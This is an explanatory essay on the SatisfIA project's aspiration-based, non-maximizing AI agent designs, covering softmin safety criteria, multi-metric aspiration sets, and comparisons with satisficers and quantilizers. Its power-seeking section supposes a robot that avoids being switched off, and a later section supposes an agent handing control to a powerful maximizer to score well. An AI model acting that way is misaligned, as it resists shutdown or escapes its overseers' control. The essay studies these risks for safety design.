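Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the action with the best safety score. They propose a softmin rule, under which the agent draws each candidate action at random with a probability proportional to

exp(−β · Σ αⱼ · gⱼ(a)),

where gⱼ(a) are the scores on the various criteria, αⱼ are their relative weights, and β determines how strongly the scores matter. At β = 0 the agent ignores them, and as β grows it comes closer to strict minimization. Suppose disordering potential is the only criterion, β is 1, and two actions lead to states with 2 and 8 possible histories. The rule gives them weights of exp(−log 2) = 1/2 and exp(−log 8) = 1/8, so the agent prefers the first by 4 to 1. At β = 2 the odds would be 16 to 1.

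Suppose the butler's target is 2.5. Taking the bus averages exactly 2.5, so it counts as both an under-achieving and an over-achieving action. The other under-achieving action is staying in, and the other over-achieving action is walking. At β = 1, the odds of drawing staying in rather than the bus are 3 to 1, and the odds of drawing walking rather than the bus are 3 to 2. The butler therefore draws both staying in and walking 45% of the time, and mixes them to average 2.5. Otherwise it takes the bus.

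The agent chooses with some randomness because the list of criteria will probably be incomplete. A combined safety score that omits something important is another misspecified objective function, and an agent that strictly minimizes it will sacrifice whatever the score omits. Strictly minimizing disordering potential would also violate the project's hypothesis III, since disordering potential is a function of the state of the world. Dima and colleagues add that "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

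That last claim holds only where harmful actions are rare. In the third post, Heitzig suggests setting β automatically so that the odds between the best and worst actions are fixed. If those odds are 10 to 1 and the agent has one careful option and a thousand equally reckless ones, it will choose the careful one only about 1% of the time. Heitzig's other suggestion seems better for such cases. The agent first discards every action whose score on one criterion lies outside the best tenth of the range, then filters the rest by the next criterion, and uses the softmin rule only for the last. Unlike a weighted sum, filtering also prevents a good score on one criterion from making up for a terrible score on another.

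### Would such an agent still seek power?

A reader of the first post objected that satisficers, agents that settle for an adequate plan, still tend to seek power, an argument that comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Suppose a robot has one possible outcome if it lets people switch it off and nine if it stays on. If each outcome is equally likely to count as adequate, a robot that picks at random among the adequate ones will stay on nine times out of ten. It does so because most of the outcomes require it to be running, not because it wants to survive. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a general version for what they call retargetable decision rules, which a change of goal can redirect from one outcome to another. The post *Parametrically retargetable decision makers tend to seek power* lists satisficers among the designs the result covers, along with quantilizers that treat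 all plans as equally likely to begin with.

Heitzig agreed that the argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers, but not that it applies to SatisfIA's agents. In Heitzig's view, the argument counts plans and so seems to assume that the agent picks among them uniformly at random. Dangerous plans may be too common for that to be safe, so Heitzig wants the agent to select plans using explicit safety criteria. The theorem is broader than this reply suggests, since it also covers agents that choose better-scoring plans more often. Heitzig's conclusion still seems right, though for a slightly different reason. The theorem requires a rule that treats outcomes alike except for how well they serve the goal, and a safety criterion breaks that symmetry because staying on has the same disordering potential whatever the goal is. In the robot's case, if all the outcomes are certain, staying on scores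 log 9 and switching off scores 0, so a softmin rule with β = 1 favors switching off by 9 to 1.

The agent applies its criteria only after it has made sure of the target. The butler's safest action is to stay at home, but when it mixes staying home with walking, it stays home only one time in six, because otherwise it would bring back too few apples. The criteria can steer the agent away from power it doesn't need, but if a task takes a lot of power to complete, the agent will acquire that power no matter how badly doing so scores.

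How much this matters depends on how much the theorems prove. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they don't show that agents would seek power in catastrophic ways. Power may be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it by any means, just as most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. This is a fair objection to deriving a catastrophe from the theorems alone, but it doesn't show that picking an adequate plan at random is safe in itself, a claim Heitzig never relied on.

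Heitzig also said in the reply that one important class of criteria would measure the agent's own power, and that the project was looking for versions a computer could calculate in reasonable time. The later paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead measures human power, based roughly on how many goals a person could attain. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. This measure resembles disordering potential, but it concerns what people can do, and the agent tries to raise it. The agent still chooses actions at random, with a preference for better ones, to limit the risk of over-optimization.

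### Getting others to maximize

The project does not yet stop an agent from getting others to maximize for it. According to a footnote in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, that would take a further rule against causing other agents to maximize, which is beyond the project's present scope.

Disordering potential might even make the problem worse. An agent that hands control to a powerful, predictable maximizer can no longer do much to disorder the world, so handing over control could earn a good score. Divergence from a default policy would discourage the handover, as long as the people the agent learned from don't delegate in the same way.

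### Whether anyone has tested the criteria

The project has published no test of either safety criterion. The experiments by Dima and colleagues measured how many rounds their algorithm needs to find suitable reference policies, and their early trials with learning involved agents with a single target. SatisfIA planned to simulate its agents in safety gridworlds, small artificial environments for exposing unsafe behaviour, but its project page gives no results. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the project's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, refers readers to the LessWrong sequence for more useful criteria than the toy ones. According to the third post in that sequence, later posts would cover those criteria and test environments, but neither topic's posts appeared in the sequence.

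Heitzig and Potham ran a gridworld experiment in 2025, but it used the measure of human power. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develops the theory of that measure further and leaves its empirical validation to a companion paper.

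## Several targets at once, and the comparison with satisficers and quantilizers

Most real tasks involve more than one quantity. In their August 2024 paper, Dima and colleagues extend the method to any number of evaluation metrics. Their example is an order for ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each, which takes three metrics (apples, oranges and euros spent). The agent's expected Totals for these metrics are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The aspiration set is the region of acceptable points, where apples and oranges add up to ten and the euros come to ten at most. The agent has to act so that its point falls inside this set.

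The set must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An agent that can reach two acceptable points can also toss a coin to choose between them, which puts its average on that line. The method therefore can't express an order for either ten apples or ten oranges, but not a mixture, because a coin toss between the two gives the same averages as buying five of each. The price limit also holds only on average, so the agent could pay two euros apiece on one trip if it found bargains on others.

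As with a single target, an expected Total can be a probability, so a client could ask for at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of damage. Dima and colleagues think such goals could eventually help with "provably safe" AI, though the proof would apply only to the agent's model of the world.

Heitzig and colleagues had sketched the idea in *Outlook*. They also planned to split complex tasks into levels of subtasks, which the paper doesn't pursue. Dima helped develop the algorithm during a five-month research internship under Heitzig in Potsdam, from March to August 2024. Dima says the internship also included writing posts on the toy models of misaligned optimization and on the single-target algorithm, which is a larger share of the sequence than the by-lines show.

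### Replacing the reachable set with a simplex

With one metric, two numbers describe every average the agent can reach. With two metrics, the reachable averages form a polygon, and with three, a polyhedron. The number of corners can grow quickly. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the reachable set of each state has ten corners. The action's reachable set is a weighted average of those two sets, and it can have up to 20 corners with two metrics or 100 with three. After a few more steps, there may be too many corners to store.

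Dima and colleagues avoid this by working with a simplex, a shape with d + 1 corners for d metrics, such as a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. They choose d + 1 reference policies and work out the expected Totals of each one from every state and after every action. Each policy's expected Totals give one corner of the simplex, and the agent can reach any point in the simplex by choosing at random among the reference policies.

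The drawback is that some reachable points fall outside the simplex. If the reference policies are to buy nothing, twelve apples or twelve oranges, the simplex is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 12). A shop might also sell a crate with ten of each, but the agent couldn't accept (10, 10) as a target without different reference policies.

### Shifting, shrinking and mixing

In each state, the agent begins with an aspiration set whose centre, x, lies in the state's simplex. It picks one action freely and can use any safety criteria to do so. For each corner of the simplex, it then picks another action in that corner's direction, meaning one whose own simplex touches the line from x to the corner. At least one such action always exists, because the reference policy for that corner supplies it.

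For each candidate, the agent slides a copy of the aspiration set until it fits inside the candidate's simplex, shrinking the copy if it is too big. It then chooses, from the probabilities that put the average of these copies inside the original set, the ones that make the free action as likely as possible.

Suitable probabilities always exist. The copies for the corner actions have moved from x towards the corners, and x lies between the corners, so some mixture of the shifts cancels out:

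Σ pᵢ · zᵢ = 0,

where zᵢ is the shift for candidate i. Each copy lies within the original set moved by zᵢ. Once the shifts cancel, the mixture lies within the original set, because the set is convex. In the worst case, the free action gets no probability at all.

Suppose the household wants three to five apples and three to five oranges on average, and the shop also sells a mixed bag with six of each. If the agent freely picks the bag on safety grounds, it can buy it with probability 5/6 and otherwise buy nothing, which averages five of each. If the household had wanted exactly four of each, the probability would have been only 2/3. The wider range lets the agent take the action it chose for safety with higher probability.

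The agent must also carry its target into the next state. In *Outlook*, Heitzig and colleagues proposed stretching the whole aspiration set along with the simplex, much as the single-target method rescales an interval. With two or more metrics, this can break the guarantee. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and there are three reference policies. The first brings home nothing, the second brings two apples in rain and one orange in sun, and the third brings two oranges in rain and one apple in sun. Their average numbers of apples and oranges are (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If the whole triangle with these corners is acceptable, stretching it allows the agent up to two apples in rain and one in sun. An agent that goes for apples in both cases averages 1.5 apples and no oranges, which is well outside the triangle.

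The paper's method moves only the centre to the matching position in the new simplex. It puts a copy of the aspiration set around that centre, with its shape and orientation unchanged, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. The new centres and the Deltas average to the old centre, and since no copy is larger than the original, the average stays inside the original set. Backward induction then extends the guarantee to the whole task, as it does for Algorithm 1.

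Dima and colleagues also describe a version that clips the sets instead of shrinking them. Clipping leaves the agent with larger sets, but each cut can add up to d + 1 new faces, so the number of corners may grow very quickly, which is the problem the simplices were meant to prevent.

Shrinking is also useful because smaller copies make it easier to give the free action a high probability. One suggested schedule reduces the set's volume by the same amount at each step until only a point is left. In a ten-step run on a 5-by-5 grid with two metrics, this kept the agent's eventual Totals inside the original set, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that for any single run.

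### What the algorithm costs

If the aspiration set is a simplex, the time needed to choose an action grows at most in proportion to d⁴, where d is the number of metrics, and to the number of available actions. Doubling the number of metrics could therefore take 16 times the work. For other shapes, the bound depends on the number of corners. This weakens the result, because the most natural instruction gives a separate range for each metric, which makes the aspiration set a box with 2^d corners, or more than a million for twenty metrics. The household could give the agent a simplex that fits inside the box, but only by ruling out some acceptable results.

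The agent also has to find reference policies that surround its target. *Outlook* suggested policies that each maximize some weighted sum of the metrics. The paper's method instead starts by choosing a random direction from the target, then works backwards through the task to find a policy whose averages lie roughly in that direction. It then searches on the opposite side of the target from the policies already found, and repeats this until the policies surround the target. Each search still maximizes how well a policy's averages line up with the desired direction, regardless of how far they are from the target.

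Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search takes, so they tested it on random tree-shaped environments. Each task had ten steps, with two actions per state and two possible results per action, giving about a million final states. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics, d, from one to eight, and the average number of trials was always below 2d + 1. With eight metrics, the search averaged fewer than 17 trials, where the minimum is nine.

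If the policies landed in completely random directions around the target, the expected number of trials would be 2d + 1. With one metric (d = 1), this amounts to tossing a coin until both sides have come up, which takes three tosses on average. The authors conjecture that the number of trials also grows linearly in other well-behaved random environments.

They consider their trees a hard case, because having only two actions leaves little choice of direction. But the target was easy. It was 5 on every metric, and an agent acting blindly would also average about 5, since each of the ten steps adds a random amount between 0 and 1. A target in the middle of the reachable set is easiest to surround, and one near the edge might take far more trials. The experiment also provides evidence only about speed, not safety.

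### One order, four agents

The difference between aiming for a target and other alternatives to maximizing is easiest to see with a single metric. Suppose an agent can order any whole number of units from 0 to 9, and each of the ten orders is equally likely under a base distribution, such as one based on people's past orders.

| Agent | Possible orders | Average order | Chance of ordering nine |
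|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Satisficer, threshold 5 | Any from 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 0 to 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 8 or 9, with equal chances | 8.5 | 50% |
| Aspiration agent, target 5 | 5, or any mixture that averages 5 | 5 | 0 to 56% |

A satisficer accepts any order that reaches the threshold, including one for nine units. SatisfIA adds that a satisficer still has an objective function for which higher values are better, and just stops searching once it has enough. An aspiration agent has no reason to consider a sixth unit an improvement.

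A related worry is that a satisficer will maximize its chance of reaching its threshold. If deliveries sometimes go missing, ordering nine gives the best chance that at least five arrive. Heitzig suggests requesting an expected value, or a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent never has to maximize its chance of success.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by expected score. Jessica Taylor introduced the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of relying on the base distribution. This holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought to measure, because a quantilizer never multiplies any action's probability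 by more than 1/q. Here it raises the probabilities of eight and nine from 10% each to 50%.

SatisfIA's design has no counterpart to this bound. Suppose that ordering nine units does 100 euros' worth of damage that no metric records, and the other orders do none. The base distribution then causes 10 euros of damage on average, and the quantilizer causes 50, which is five times as much and the most the bound allows. An aspiration agent that always orders five causes no damage, but one that mixes orders of zero and nine causes about 56 euros on average, although it meets its target perfectly. If people ordered nine only once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would order nine at most five times in a million, while the aspiration agent could still order it more than half the time.

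Designers could give the aspiration agent the same protection by capping each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. Ordering four or six units with equal probability would respect that cap and also average five. The project's criterion of staying close to a default policy is similar, but it makes unusual actions less likely without setting a fixed limit on their probability, except for actions that the default policy never takes.

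Taylor's bound is only useful if the base distribution is already fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains why a distribution that comes from a human teacher might be. Teachers may forget to penalize some failures, but they shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent with q = 0.2 quantilizes each step separately, a disaster that requires ten particular actions in a row can become 5¹⁰ (almost ten million) times as likely.

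Heitzig counts quantilizers as optimizers, with some justification. If no order can have a probability above 50%, the highest possible average is 8.5 units, which the quantilizer achieves. It is therefore a maximizer with a cap on its probabilities. That doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous, since the cap produces the bound.

### When a satisficer stops being one

Dima and colleagues show that their agent can start out as a satisficer and then stop being one. If the apple-buying butler must bring home at least 2.5 apples on average, its aspiration starts as 2.5 to 6, where 6 is the most it can get. If it takes the unreliable bus, it can expect only 2 to 4 apples, so the aspiration shrinks to that range. At the market, where 3 to 6 apples are available, the agent keeps the aspiration's width of 2 and centres it within the available range, which gives 3.5 to 5.5. A satisficer at the market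 could buy six apples every time, but this agent can do so at most five times in six, and buys three otherwise.

The change happens because the aspiration doesn't widen again when the agent's options do. If it did, the range at the market would be 3 to 6 again, and the agent could keep accepting the maximum. Dima and colleagues say that letting the aspiration widen again would make the agent behave like a quantilizer, but that this isn't feasible with more than one metric. The example of the apples and oranges in rain and sun shows the problem.

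They describe quantilizing loosely, as giving every feasible average above some threshold a positive probability. This description leaves out the base distribution, so Taylor's bound wouldn't carry over to the modified agent.

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* lists two other related approaches. A decision transformer is a neural network that learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the total reward that followed. The user enters a desired total, and the network predicts the actions. This total is close to a simple aspiration, but whether the network meets it depends on its training. Active inference describes the goal as a probability distribution over desired observations, and the agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. This allows for moderate goals, but the agent still minimizes a single measure of mismatch and uncertainty.

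### The work since 2024

Dima and colleagues presented the paper at the 2024 International Conference on Algorithmic Decision Theory. They revised it in February 2025, and Springer published it in the proceedings that year. The Python code is public.

In the learning version that Dima and colleagues suggest, each trial in the search for reference policies would become a round of learning. If the linear conjecture holds, eight metrics would need about 17 rounds on average. An existing method for learning to meet convex constraints may need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² to get its error below ε, or on the order of 10,000 rounds for an error of 0.01. The first figure is a conjectured average and the second is based on an upper limit, so the real advantage could be much smaller. Learning would also make the safety criteria harder to apply, because an agent needs the transition probabilities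 to calculate disordering potential and would have to learn those as well.

During the internship at Inria, Dima connected the proof assistant Lean to a system that turns verified programs from another proof assistant, Rocq, into runnable code (*Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline*, 2025). The programs ran about 2.5 times slower than those from Lean's own compiler, largely because Lean can safely overwrite data that a program no longer needs. Dima is now on the Peregrine Project team, which is building a shared code generator for several proof assistants. *Peregrine* (2026) describes using the generator to produce working code from a blockchain protocol's specification.

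The 2024 paper keeps the metrics separate because it may not be obvious how to combine them, but in later work on human power, Heitzig and Potham combine the power of all the people affected into one number. They require that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases this number, and that adding a person of unlimited power leaves it unchanged. They also require that some losses to one person be too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. A separate minimum for each person's power would fit the 2024 framework directly, but with one metric per person, the number of metrics would soon be very large.
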